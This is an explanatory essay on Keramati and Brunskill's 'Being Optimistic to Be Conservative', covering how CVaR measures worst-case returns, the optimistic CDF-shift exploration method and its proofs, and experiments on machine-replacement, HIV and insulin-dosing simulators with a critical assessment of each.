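# Keramati and Brunskill on Quickly Learning Policies That Avoid Bad Outcomes (CVaR Reinforcement Learning)

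## Why optimize the worst outcomes, and what CVaR measures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error which decisions lead to good results. Most methods are designed to get the best average result. In *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (2019), Ramtin Keramati, Alex Tamkin, Christoph Dann and Emma Brunskill aim instead to make the bad outcomes as good as possible. They measure this with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result over the worst fraction of cases, which people in finance often call expected shortfall. They study how a program can find a policy with good CVaR from little experience. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in April 2020.

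Keramati, the first author, was at Stanford's Institute of Computational and Mathematical Engineering, Tamkin was in Stanford's computer science department, and Dann was at Carnegie Mellon. Brunskill leads a research group at Stanford, where she is a tenured associate professor of computer science, according to the AISTATS conference's notice *Keynote: Emma Brunskill* (2026). On her research page, she describes her goal as building systems that learn from few samples to make good decisions robustly. The paper stresses speed because she has in mind problems like treating advanced liver cancer, where no good simulator exists and nobody can run a million trials.

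### Policies, returns and exploration

The authors model the world as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the learner is in some state, takes an action, collects a random reward and moves to a random next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. For a factory machine that ages, the state could be its age, the actions to replace it or keep it running, and the reward minus the cost. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish, and its return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards possibly discounted. Because the rewards and next states are random, a single policy has a distribution of returns.

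The learner doesn't know the odds, so it can't find a good policy by computation alone. It sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it has to use some episodes to try actions it knows little about. Otherwise, it may settle on a mediocre policy and never find a better one. This is the exploration problem. Trying actions at random solves it eventually, but this is slow when a good outcome requires a long run of right choices. Theorists had worked out efficient ways to explore for the best average return, but Keramati and colleagues knew of no earlier work on efficient exploration for CVaR in MDPs.

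### What CVaR measures

Fix a risk level α, say 0.25. The CVaR of a policy at that level is its average return over the worst quarter of outcomes. For a random return X, the formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\sup_{\nu}\left\{\nu-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\nu-X)^+\big]\right\}$$

Here (ν − X)⁺ is the amount by which the return falls short of ν, or zero if it doesn't, and "sup" means the highest value over all choices of ν. The formula goes back to Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (1999), which states it for losses instead of gains.

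ν can be read as a target for the return. Raising the target slightly raises the first term by the same amount. It also increases the shortfall whenever the return is below the target, which happens with probability F(ν), where F is the cumulative distribution function of the return. The net gain per unit is 1 − F(ν)/α, which is positive until a fraction α of the returns lie below the target and negative after that, so the best target is the α-quantile. At that point, the second term is the average distance of the worst returns below the target, and subtracting it from the target leaves the average of those returns.

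Averaging all returns up to the quantile gives the same answer as the CVaR formula for continuous distributions, but it can fail when individual returns have positive probability. Suppose the return is 0 with probability 0.1 and 10 otherwise. The 0.25-quantile is 10, so averaging all returns of 10 or less includes every return and gives the mean, 9. The worst quarter of outcomes consists of the 0.1 probability at 0 and another 0.15 at 10, so its average is 6, which matches the formula.

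The final choice in Keramati and Brunskill's machine-replacement task shows why the worst outcomes matter. Replacing the old machine costs 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.35. Keeping it costs 8 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Both costs are normally distributed, so the worst quarter of outcomes averages about 1.27 standard deviations above the mean.

| Last choice | Average cost | Spread | Cost exceeded in the worst quarter of cases | Average cost in that worst quarter |
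|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 10 | 0.35 | 10.2 | 10.4 |
| Keep | 8 | 10 | 14.7 | 20.7 |

Keeping the machine wins on average, and it turns out cheaper about 58% of the time. Over the worst quarter of cases it costs twice as much as replacing. (The authors' notation leaves some room to read the 10 as a variance. In that case the worst quarter for keeping averages about 12.0, and replacing still wins.)

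The fourth column is the α-quantile, or value at risk. Replacing the machine is also better by this measure, but value at risk marks only where the bad cases begin. If the most expensive tenth of outcomes became ten times as expensive, the value at risk at α = 0.25 would not change, while the CVaR would get far worse. Value at risk can also be higher for a merged portfolio than for its two parts added together, which cannot happen with CVaR. Variance has a different flaw, because unusually good outcomes raise it as much as unusually bad ones. With these numbers, the normal distribution gives keeping the machine about a one-in-five chance of a negative cost, and those outcomes increase the variance. The single worst case can't be used here because a normal distribution doesn't have one. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) notes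 that CVaR equals the mean at α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α shrinks to zero.

Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that minimizing variance, value at risk or CVaR leads to the same portfolio when losses are normally distributed and the expected return is held at the same minimum. The choice of measure matters when the averages differ, as with the machine, or when the distribution is lopsided.

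### The case for CVaR

The paper's argument starts with the example of a patient who needs a knee replacement. The patient will have that operation once or twice, and may care more about the range of results from a single operation than about the average over hundreds. Brunskill (2019) made the more general point, in slides for a talk at the Institute for Advanced Study, that an individual experiences one trajectory and gets one return.

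This refutes one argument for the mean, that luck evens out over many repetitions, but it doesn't establish that CVaR is the right alternative. Expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, also applies to single gambles, and its utilities can reflect how much a patient dreads a crippled knee. CVaR is also an average, taken over bad cases of which the patient will live through at most one. So the premise supports looking at the whole distribution, but not any particular summary of it. The best defense of CVaR is probably the practical one that a patient can understand and weigh the statement "if you end up in the unlucky quarter, this is what to expect."

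Brunskill adds in her slides that organizations often care about equity for everyone in the distribution. If a hospital treats many patients with one policy, the returns are distributed across those patients, and CVaR describes how the worst-off fare. On her research page, she writes that optimizing the average can be inequitable. She gives the example of tutoring software, where models fitted to a whole population may leave some students without enough support.

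This argument also has a gap. The CVaR is the same whether the worst quarter of outcomes falls on people at random each time or always on the same people, and most of us would judge those two situations very differently. Still, CVaR offers some protection without anyone having to name the groups in advance. Any group that makes up at least a fraction α of the patients has an average outcome no worse than the CVaR, because no group of that size can do worse on average than the worst α of all cases. Smaller groups have no such guarantee.

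Optimizing CVaR also guards against some errors in the model. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) considered an adversary who can multiply the transition probabilities of an MDP, as long as the product of the multipliers along any trajectory is at most 1/α. They proved that the expected cost under the worst such changes equals the CVaR of the cost in the original model. At α = 0.25 the limit is 4, so the adversary can double the probability of a bad move at two steps or quadruple it at one, but cannot quadruple it at both. A policy with a low CVaR therefore also has a low expected cost in every model the adversary could produce within that limit.

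They tested this on a grid with 80 obstacles, where a simulated vehicle had to reach a destination without colliding. They planned routes on the correct map and then shifted each obstacle by one cell with probability 0.5. Over 400 runs, the policy that minimized average cost failed more than 120 times. The policy for α = 0.11 failed 5 times, and the cost of its successful routes was only about 4% higher.

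That is a striking difference for a small sacrifice, though the theorem doesn't explain all of it. The theorem covers errors in the model's probabilities, but a shifted obstacle can cause a collision that was impossible on the planning map. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, point out that the multipliers affect only events with nonzero probability, so the guarantee doesn't cover anything the model rules out. They also report that a 2023 counterexample refuted the claim that Chow and colleagues' planning algorithm always finds the best policy. The equivalence between CVaR and robustness is a separate result and still holds.

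### Three objections to the objective

Economists usually model risk aversion with a concave utility function, in which each further gain counts for less. Such a function can explain why most people would take 900,000 dollars for certain over an even chance of 2 million. For the last choice about the machine, it works to write this function into the reward and run an ordinary algorithm. With an exponential utility, any risk-aversion coefficient above about 0.04 makes replacing the better option.

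Over many steps it generally fails. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if two step-by-step rewards rank all trajectories alike, their returns differ only by a shift and a positive scaling. So no step-by-step reward can reproduce a curved utility of the return. Whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the learner has already collected, but an ordinary reward depends only on the current state and action. There are exceptions, such as tree-shaped environments, but the designer then has to know the environment in detail, and the new reward would not carry over to another one.

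A defender of utility can answer by adding the running total to the state and giving the utility as a reward at the end. This is a good answer, and it makes the two approaches very similar. Wang and colleagues do much the same for CVaR. Once ν is fixed, the expression inside the CVaR formula is the expectation of a concave utility, with slope 1/α below ν and slope zero above it. The remaining difference is that ν depends on the policy's own distribution, whereas an ordinary utility function is fixed. CVaR is therefore not the only rational way to be cautious, but people can interpret its parameter, which is the reason *Return Capping* (2025) gives for working with the CVaR of whole-episode returns.

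The choice of α also needs to be justified. Keramati and colleagues use α = 0.25 in their main experiments, and 0.1 and 0.5 in extra runs on the machine task, but they don't derive any of these values from the needs of a patient or a factory. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) report in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that values between 0.01 and 0.05 are common. The choice can change which policy is best, as it does in a test environment in *Burning RED* (2024), where the best policy switches at an α of about 0.8. Tolerance for risk may also shift as circumstances change, so *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels* (2025) lets α vary over time.

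The sensible way to handle the choice of α is to find the value at which the decision changes. For the last machine choice, replacing is better at every α below about 0.89 (or 0.56, if the 10 is a variance), so 0.1 and 0.25 lead to the same decision. When the decision changes within the plausible range of α, the robustness result suggests estimating the factor by which the model might be wrong and setting α to one over that factor. Checking many levels requires more training, though, because Godbout and Durand advise training a separate policy for each target level of risk.

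I'd expect a doctor to object that CVaR ignores every patient above the tail. Two treatments with the same worst quarter of outcomes tie at α = 0.25, even if one is far better for the other three quarters of patients, and a tiny gain in the tail outweighs any loss above it. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) calls this a major drawback and uses spectral risk measures instead, which average over the whole distribution with more weight on the worse outcomes. Another option is to maximize the mean subject to a floor on the CVaR. The best defense of Keramati and Brunskill's paper, from Brunskill's slides, is that its exploration method acts on the whole distribution of returns, so it could serve other objectives too.

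Discarding the good outcomes can also hamper learning. In a maze that Greenberg and colleagues designed, the short path to the target crosses a zone where, one time in five, a guard takes an average of 32 points, twice the reward for reaching the target. The long path has the better CVaR. A standard learner that adjusts its policy using only the worst 5% of its episodes trains on runs that met the guard or never reached the target, so it never learns the long path. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success". Their remedy includes starting at α = 1 and lowering it gradually, which suggests that the problem is how such methods learn, not CVaR as a goal. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) still lists blindness to success among the limitations of these methods.

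### Planning, learning safely and learning quickly

Brunskill's slides divide risk-sensitive reinforcement learning into three problems. The first is planning a safe policy from existing data, which control theorists have studied extensively. The second is learning a safe policy while avoiding very poor outcomes during learning. Methods for this typically assume that similar situations have similar consequences, and they don't usually aim to learn from few samples. The third, which Keramati and colleagues address, is learning a safe policy quickly.

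A method that learns quickly can still produce bad episodes while it learns. This is a problem in the knee operation example, because a patient whom the program treats while it is still exploring also gets only one return. The authors limit their method to settings where some outcomes are "undesirable but not catastrophic", and Brunskill told her audience that it is unsuitable when the stakes are extremely high.

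## How optimism about the tail guides exploration

In *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, Keramati and colleagues apply caution and optimism to different kinds of uncertainty. The caution applies to luck, which affects results even when all the odds are known, so they use CVaR to evaluate a policy by its unlucky cases. The optimism applies to the uncertainty that comes from having seen only a few results of each action. Where data are scarce, their program assumes that the bad cases are milder than they have looked so far. This assumption weakens as data come in, leaving an ordinary CVaR estimate.

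A program that assumed the worst about every insulin dose it had rarely tried would stop learning about those doses, because it would avoid them and never collect the results that could correct that assumption. If the program instead overrates a dose, it tries the dose and uses the results to correct its estimate.

### From optimistic averages to optimistic distributions

Optimism was already the standard way to explore efficiently for average returns. In Brunskill's description, the program computes an optimistic estimate of each action's average return, then takes the action with the highest estimate. A common estimate is the observed average plus a bonus proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the program has tried the action in that state. An action can have the highest estimate because it is good or because it has rarely been tried, and it is worth trying in either case.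 According to Brunskill's slides, optimistic methods achieve the best possible worst-case guarantees in finite MDPs. With ε-greedy exploration, which takes a random action with probability ε and the best-looking one otherwise, the total shortfall from the best policy can grow in proportion to the number of steps.

Adding an optimism bonus to the average return is a poor way to explore when the goal is a good CVaR. In the last choice of the machine task, a program that is optimistic about averages will settle on keeping the machine, although replacing it has a far better CVaR. CVaR is also estimated from less data, since after 100 trials the average uses all 100 results but the CVaR at α = 0.05 uses only about five. Keramati and Brunskill's method therefore makes an optimistic estimate of the whole distribution of returns, then takes the action whose optimistic distribution has the highest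 CVaR.

This requires a program that learns distributions. Distributional reinforcement learning supplies one, and Keramati and colleagues build on a version from DeepMind. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, start from the equation

$$Z(s,a)\overset{D}{=}R(s,a)+\gamma\,Z(s',a')$$

Z(s, a) is the random return after taking action a in state s, R is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The D means the two sides have the same distribution. The program can therefore use its estimate for the next state to improve its estimate for the current one, without waiting for the episode to end.

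C51, an algorithm by Bellemare and colleagues, represents each distribution on a fixed grid of possible returns, originally 51 of them, and a neural network learns the probability of each. In the machine task, the grid runs from −50 to 50 in steps of 2. Bellemare and colleagues used C51 to maximize average scores in Atari games. They stress that the learned distribution describes randomness in the world, not uncertainty about the world. A program with three data points can learn a narrow distribution that is completely wrong, so it needs a separate source of optimism.

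### Shifting the distribution

Keramati and colleagues add it with an optimism operator, which lowers the estimated CDF F at every return below the highest possible one, V_max:

$$\tilde F(x)=\max\left\{F(x)-\frac{c}{\sqrt n},\;0\right\}\ \text{ for } x<V_{\max},\qquad \tilde F(V_{\max})=1$$

The optimism operator moves probability c/√n from the lowest returns to V_max, the highest possible return, where n is the number of times the action has been tried in that state. The constant c sets the strength of the optimism. An untried action has all its probability on V_max.

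The form of the shift comes from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality of 1956. Given n independent samples from any distribution, the observed CDF is within √(ln(2/δ)/2n) of the true CDF at every point simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, this distance is 1.36/√n. Lowering the observed CDF by this distance gives a curve that is nowhere above the true CDF, with the same confidence. A lower CDF means better returns. Keramati and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the inequality in reinforcement learning. The inequality is still a standard tool for bounding CVaR, and *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) generalizes bounds of this type.

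Suppose an action's estimated returns are 2, 4, 6 and 8, all equally likely, and the possible returns run from 0 to 10. With α = 0.25 the plain CVaR is 2. With c = 0.5 the operator gives the following:

| Trials n | Shift c/√n | Probabilities of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 after the shift | Optimistic CVaR | Plain CVaR plus a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 | 12 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.20, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.05 | 2.4 | 4 |
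| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.245, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.005 | 2.04 | 2.2 |

The last column shows the alternative of adding a bonus to the CVaR itself. The bonus is the shift times the range of returns divided by α, which is the most that a CDF error of that size could change a CVaR. After four trials this method gives 12, more than the action can return. Liang and Luo (2023), in *A Distribution Optimization Framework for Confidence Bounds of Risk Measures*, proved that shifting the CDF gives the tightest upper bound that the DKW band allows, for CVaR and for any other risk measure that never gets worse when returns improve. They also report that in bandit problems, where each episode is a single choice, Tamkin and colleagues found in 2019 that exploring with the shifted CDF outperformed a bonus method by an order of magnitude.

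The optimistic CVaR skips the worst fraction c/√n of the estimated distribution and averages over the next fraction α, counting any part that runs past the top of the distribution as V_max. Until the number of trials n exceeds (c/α)², the program therefore ignores the entire worst fraction α, which is the part that the plain CVaR averages. With c = 0.5, this threshold is 4 trials at α = 0.25, 100 at α = 0.05 and 2,500 at α = 0.01.

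Some of that is unavoidable, since rare bad cases take many trials to show up. But the shift is also larger in the tail than it needs to be, because it lowers the CDF by the same amount everywhere, while the standard error of an estimated probability p, √(p(1−p)/n), shrinks as p approaches zero. A shift with c = 0.5 is one standard error at the median and about five at the 1% point. For very small α, a band that narrowed toward the tail would waste fewer trials.

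### One step of the algorithm

After each action, the program does the following:

1. It observes the reward and the next state. For every action available there, it turns the learned probabilities into a CDF and shifts it down by c/√n.
2. It computes the CVaR of each shifted CDF and picks the action with the highest.
3. It takes that action's shifted distribution, multiplies each return on the grid by the discount factor and adds the reward it has just received. This is the backup.
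4. The new values usually fall between grid points, so it projects them back by splitting each one's probability between its two neighbors. On the machine task's grid, with a reward of 0 and γ = 0.99, a return of −10 becomes −9.9, so 95% of its probability goes to −10 and 5% to −8.
5. It moves the learned probabilities for the previous state and action toward the result. Then it takes the action it has picked.

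Removing the shift and replacing the CVaR with the average gives essentially C51. To evaluate a given policy, the program takes the next action from that policy. A 2022 proof showed that when the program chooses actions itself, picking the one with the best CVaR at each step can miss the policy with the best CVaR for the whole episode.

The backup uses the shifted distribution, so optimism about a distant state spreads to the states that lead to it. This makes the program favor actions that lead toward unexplored states many steps away, which ε-greedy exploration doesn't do.

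The shifts also add up over successive steps, much as bonuses on average rewards do. In a chain of 25 steps without random moves, the estimate for the first state eventually contains 25 shifts. With c = 0.5 and α = 0.25, the program ignores the worst quarter of returns from that state until it has tried each step about 2,500 times, compared with 4 times for a single decision. The program can still act well long before then, because it only has to rank the actions correctly.

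### Counting when nothing repeats exactly

The shift needs a count n. With 25 machine states the program can simply keep a tally, but a patient's blood glucose is a continuous quantity and almost never takes exactly the same value twice. Keramati and colleagues therefore use pseudo-counts, a technique from earlier work on exploration in Atari games. They train a density model ρ, a neural network that estimates how likely each combination of state and action is, given what the program has experienced. The prediction gain (PG) is the rise in log ρ(s, a) when the model trains on (s, a) once more. A familiar combination barely changes the model, while a new one changes it a lot. The pseudo-count is

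$$\hat n=\frac{1}{\exp\!\big(\kappa\,t^{-1/2}\,\mathrm{PG}^+\big)-1}$$

where t is the number of training steps, κ is a constant, and PG⁺ is the prediction gain or zero, whichever is larger. To see why this works, leave out κt^(−1/2) and suppose that the model just records frequencies. One more visit raises the frequency by a factor of about 1 + 1/n, so the exponential is 1 + 1/n and the formula returns n.

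The program needs these counts before it acts, for every action it might take. Trying each action and then undoing it would be slow, and few environments allow actions to be undone. The authors instead use a gradient to estimate the gain. One training step with learning rate η moves the model's parameters by η∇log ρ, so to first order it raises log ρ by η‖∇log ρ‖². The program can compute this for each action without taking any of them. The estimate is biased, but the authors found that it worked well.

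The constant κ makes the strength of the optimism hard to interpret. When the pseudo-count is large, the shift is proportional to c√κ, so cutting κ to a quarter has the same effect as halving c. In both medical simulators κ is 10⁻⁵. If the model recorded frequencies exactly, a value this small would inflate the counts at least 100,000-fold and leave almost no optimism. The squared gradients of a neural network can be very large, which presumably offsets this, but the paper does not report the resulting counts.

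### Two guarantees for evaluating a policy

In a real MDP the DKW inequality doesn't apply directly, because the program builds its estimate for one state from its estimates for others and not from n independent returns. The authors prove two results to address this problem.

Keramati and colleagues show in Proposition 1 that updates still converge with the optimism operator. They measure the distance between two distributions by the Cramér distance, the square root of the integral of the squared difference between their CDFs, and take the largest value over all states and actions. The proof relies on *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which shows that, under a fixed policy, a backup multiplies this distance by at most √γ and the projection never increases it. The optimism operator doesn't increase it either, because lowering two CDFs by the same amount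 leaves the gap between them unchanged wherever both stay above zero, and cutting them off at zero cannot widen it. The whole update therefore still shrinks the distance, and repeating it converges to the same distributions from any starting point. At γ = 0.99 the guaranteed rate is slow, with the distance halving about every 138 rounds. The distributions it converges to are also optimistic, and they approach the true ones only as the counts grow.

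Theorem 2 applies when the program estimates the rewards and transition probabilities of a finite MDP from a fixed batch of data. If c is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimated CVaR of the policy is optimistic, meaning that it is at least the true CVaR, for every state, action and α at once.

The proof works with CDFs and starts from the true distributions, since any starting point leads to the same answer. It then applies one optimistic backup. The estimated rewards and transition probabilities can both introduce errors. If the shift is at least as large as their combined effect, the new CDF is nowhere above the true one, and the same argument covers every later backup. A CDF that is nowhere above another has at least as high a CVaR at every α, so the theorem covers all risk levels without a larger c.

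Both results take the policy as given, so they don't show that a learning program will find a good one. Such a program keeps changing its policy and chooses which data to collect. Optimism alone doesn't ensure learning either, since a program that always output V_max would satisfy the theorem's inequality and learn nothing. The speed of learning depends on how quickly the estimates fall to the true values while the program chooses its own actions. The paper gives no bound on this, and Brunskill's slides list such a bound as an open problem.

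An example from Bellemare and colleagues shows why choosing actions is harder to analyze, even for average returns. One action pays 0, and another pays 1.01 or −0.99 with equal probability, for an average of 0.01. If the program underestimates the second action's payoffs by 0.02, it switches to the first. Its estimate for the preceding state then changes from a gamble between roughly 1 and −1 to a certain 0. The update has turned an error of 0.02 into an error of 1, so it does not always shrink distances. The estimated averages still converge in that setting, but Keramati and colleagues knew of no comparable result for policies that maximize CVaR.

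### How much optimism the proof needs

DKW bounds the errors in the rewards, but errors in the transition probabilities are harder to bound. The published conference version bounds their total, which makes c grow with the square root of the number of states. For 25 states and δ = 0.05, it requires c to be about 21. Keramati and colleagues write there that "relatively little optimism" is enough, which is hard to accept because at c = 21 all the probability stays on V_max until an action has been tried more than 440 times.

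The longer version improves on this. Errors in the transition probabilities matter only through their effect on the CDF, which is an average over next states, and an average is easier to estimate than every probability separately. A CDF has infinitely many points, so the proof rounds it to K levels and checks only where it crosses them. With S states and A actions, equation 18 of the appendix requires

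$$c\;\ge\;\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln\tfrac{3SA}{\delta}}+\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln\tfrac{3SA\cdot SK}{\delta}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{2S}{K^2}\ln\tfrac{6SA}{\delta}}$$

The three terms account for the rewards, the transitions at the checked points and the rounding. The authors set K = √S and say the result grows with ln(SA/δ), but by this formula it grows only with the square root of that logarithm.

For the machine task, which has 25 states and 2 actions, the formula gives c as about 8.7 when δ = 0.05. The proof allows any K, and choosing K = 250 lowers c to about 5.0. Even for a single decision at α = 0.25, the program would ignore the worst quarter of returns for the first 400 trials with c = 5.0, or for about 1,200 with c = 8.7.

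On the machine task, the authors used much less optimism than the theorem requires, trying c = 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2. In the medical simulators, they tried seven values from 0.2 to 5 and chose 0.5 for diabetes and 0.8 for HIV. These two choices can't be compared directly with 8.7, because the states are continuous and κ rescales the counts.

Small values of c can still be sensible. With independent samples, exact counts and a large sample size, a shift with c = 0.5 puts the entire CDF at or below the true one only about 39% of the time. At the 25% point alone, the shift is about 1.15 standard errors, which is enough about seven times out of eight. The theorem's guarantee covers every state, action and risk level at once, while learning for one α requires much less. The theory justifies the direction of the shift and its 1/√n decline, but the amount of optimism in the experiments came from tuning.

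## What the experiments showed, and whether learning itself was safe

The proofs cover only the evaluation of a fixed policy, so the evidence that the method learns quickly comes from simulations. Keramati and colleagues simulated replacing an aging machine, treating HIV and dosing insulin for type 1 diabetes. In the main runs they judged the learned policies by their CVaR at α = 0.25.

### The three tasks

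The machine task is a chain of 25 states. Replacing the machine ends the episode, at an average cost that falls steadily from about 23 in the first state to 10 in the last. Before the last state, keeping the machine costs almost nothing and leads to the next state. In the last state, keeping it costs less on average than replacing it but is far riskier. The policy with the best CVaR keeps the machine 24 times and then replaces it, while the policy with the best average never replaces it. The researchers could compute the best CVaR exactly, which let them check whether a program had reached it.

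On a chain like this, a program that picked every action at random would reach the last state about once in 17 million episodes. ε-greedy exploration does much better, because it mostly takes the action that looks best, and each step along the chain lowers the cost of replacement by about 0.5. But in the schedule that worked best for it, ε falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and stays there. At that level, even a program that has learned to wait replaces the machine by accident on 5% of steps, so it reaches the last state in only about 29% of episodes.

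The HIV simulator describes a patient by six continuous quantities, including the numbers of infected cells and free virus particles. The program can prescribe a reverse transcriptase inhibitor, a protease inhibitor, both or neither, and it makes 50 decisions over 1,000 days. The usual setup has a decision every 5 days, but the authors chose every 20 days to make the experiments faster. They note that this also makes exploration harder, because one wrong choice can drastically destabilize the patient.

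The original HIV model is deterministic, so the same prescriptions always give the same return. The worst quarter of outcomes then has the same average as all of them, so maximizing CVaR is the same as maximizing the mean. Keramati and Brunskill therefore added Gaussian noise, N(0, 0.01), to the efficacy of each drug, which is 0.7 for the first type and 0.3 for the second. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a third of the weaker drug's efficacy, if 0.01 is a variance, but is ten times smaller if 0.01 is the standard deviation. Either way, the policy with the best CVaR can now differ from the one with the best mean, but the paper doesn't show by how much.

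For diabetes, the authors used an open-source version of a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved as a substitute for certain preclinical trials. The program receives the patient's blood glucose and meal size and picks one of six insulin doses, from zero to the pump's maximum. An episode lasts 10 hours and has five decisions, one at the start and one after each of four meals. (The appendix lists four meals, but the main text has five.) The reward is highest at a glucose level of 6 mmol/L and penalizes a shortfall twice as heavily as an equal excess. Here, too, the authors added noise, changing the size of each dose at random and delaying the injection by up to 15 minutes.

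### Baselines and results

The main baseline is the same program with ε-greedy exploration in place of the optimism operator. The longer version of the paper adds an implicit quantile network (IQN), another distributional method that explores ε-greedily. The third baseline is CVaR-AC, which Yinlam Chow and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh published in 2014. It is an actor-critic method, which trains one model to choose actions and another to evaluate them. It maximizes the average return subject to a limit on CVaR and explores only through the randomness of its own policy.

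Keramati and Brunskill report that their method quickly reached the best possible CVaR on the machine task and learned faster than ε-greedy at α = 0.1 and 0.5. On the HIV task, it clearly beat both ε-greedy and IQN. For the diabetes patients, they claim only that optimism can "consistently equal or significantly improve over" ε-greedy. The results are learning curves, averaged over 10 runs with 95% confidence intervals. The paper gives no table of final scores or episodes saved, so it doesn't quantify "much faster" with a single number.

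The comparison with ε-greedy looks fair. Both programs used the same neural network in the medical tasks, and the authors tried about ten exploration schedules for ε-greedy against four to seven levels of optimism for their own method. They also turned off ε-greedy's random actions when measuring its performance. On the machine and HIV tasks, they tuned and tested on the same problem, which they admit can give misleading results. For diabetes, they tuned on one virtual adult and tested on three others with the same settings. This is the most convincing evidence, although each program learned its policy for each new patient from scratch.

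The comparison with CVaR-AC is weaker. Keramati and Brunskill's implementation of it performed poorly even on the machine task, so they left it out of the other two. They point to its many settings, including three learning-rate schedules, as a reason. A failed implementation is little evidence about the original method, and without CVaR-AC, almost all of the evidence comes from comparing optimism with random exploration.

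A program that is optimistic about average returns would have been a more informative baseline. The authors thought comparing with any average-maximizing method would be uninformative because the objectives differ. But without that comparison, it's hard to tell how much of the gain on the medical tasks comes from optimism about the tail and how much comes from exploring systematically.

### Later tests of related methods

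Researchers have since tested several related algorithms, and one of these tests includes that missing baseline. In *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a program must cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, choosing among routes with different risks and rewards. With α = 0.33, a program that was optimistic about CVaR converged within 40 episodes. Neither a program that was optimistic about the average nor one that pursued CVaR without optimism converged. This suggests that pursuing CVaR matters as well as optimism. However, the program that converged used a different algorithm from Keramati and Brunskill's, and the one without optimism didn't even explore by taking random actions.

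The most similar method is the bandit algorithm by Tamkin and colleagues, which also shifts the CDF. Baudry, Gautron and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits*, tested it on a crop simulator where a farmer picks one of four dates to plant maize. They added up how far the CVaR fell short of always picking the best date over 10,000 choices. At α = 0.2, the total was 4,867 tons per hectare for a method that adds a bonus to the CVaR, 1,024 for the shifted CDF and 202 for a form of Thompson sampling. For each date, this form of Thompson sampling gives random weights to the past yields and to one imaginary yield at the highest possible value, then computes the CVaR. It picks the date with the highest CVaR.

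Shifting the CDF again beat the bonus by a wide margin, but Thompson sampling beat both. In a separate test at α = 0.01, the two optimistic methods were still losing at a constant rate when the test ended, as might be expected when a shift hides the far tail until there are many trials. Baudry and colleagues attribute this to unnecessarily loose confidence bounds. Keramati and Brunskill tuned their shift well below its theoretical size, so their version might have done better. Even so, this is good evidence that optimism is not the fastest way to learn a CVaR policy, at least for single decisions.

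*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) was inspired by earlier optimistic methods, including this one. Its method maximizes the average reward while limiting the CVaR of a separate cost, and it measures uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagree instead of by counts. In a version of the guarded maze by Greenberg and colleagues, when the guard was rare, an existing risk-averse method got stuck and took neither route to the goal. With optimistic exploration, the program found the long, safe route. Optimistic exploration therefore seems to work without C51 or pseudo-counts.

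*Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues, 2026) tested risk-averse learning in the same open-source glucose simulator, with programs that saw only the current glucose level, not the meals. A program that maximizes an exponential utility kept a virtual adult stable. A standard average-maximizing method drove the same virtual patient into fatal hypoglycemia (low blood glucose), and versions of the paper's own method without risk aversion gave too much insulin. These results support risk aversion in insulin dosing, but the experiment did not compare ways of exploring.

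### Severe glucose events during learning

The diabetes task also shows what happened to the virtual patients while the programs were still learning. Keramati and colleagues counted the training episodes in which a patient had a severe episode of low or high blood glucose, using an established clinical risk measure:

| Virtual patient | ε-greedy | Optimistic method |
|---|---|---|
| Adult 3 | 11.2% ± 3.6 | 4.2% ± 2.3 |
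| Adult 4 | 2.3% ± 0.3 | 1.4% ± 0.6 |
| Adult 5 | 3.3% ± 0.3 | 1.7% ± 0.6 |

Optimism roughly halved the number of bad episodes. Keramati and Brunskill call this a side benefit of learning faster, because a program that finds a good policy sooner spends fewer episodes on bad ones. The ε-greedy baseline probably contributes to the difference too, because it gives random doses on purpose. In its best-performing schedule, 90% of doses are random at the start, and that share takes about 345 episodes to halve.

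The algorithm doesn't limit the harm in any one episode. The optimism operator discounts a dose's worst results most heavily when the program has tried that dose only a few times, which is when a careful doctor would worry most. The percentages aren't small, and because they are averages over all of training, they don't show whether most of the harm came early. If the 10-hour episodes ran back to back, adult 3's rate of 4.2% would mean a severe event about every ten days, and adult 4's rate of 1.4% would mean one about every month. The simulator also resets the patient after each episode, so harm doesn't carry over as it would in a real patient.

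The authors acknowledge this, which is why they limit the method to outcomes that are "undesirable but not catastrophic". In the slides for her talk, listed as *Towards Structural Risk Minimization for RL* (2019), Brunskill raises the concern that the resulting actions may not be safe, and answers "Yes!" She adds that there are no guarantees on each episode's return and that the method is "Not suitable for extremely high stakes scenarios".

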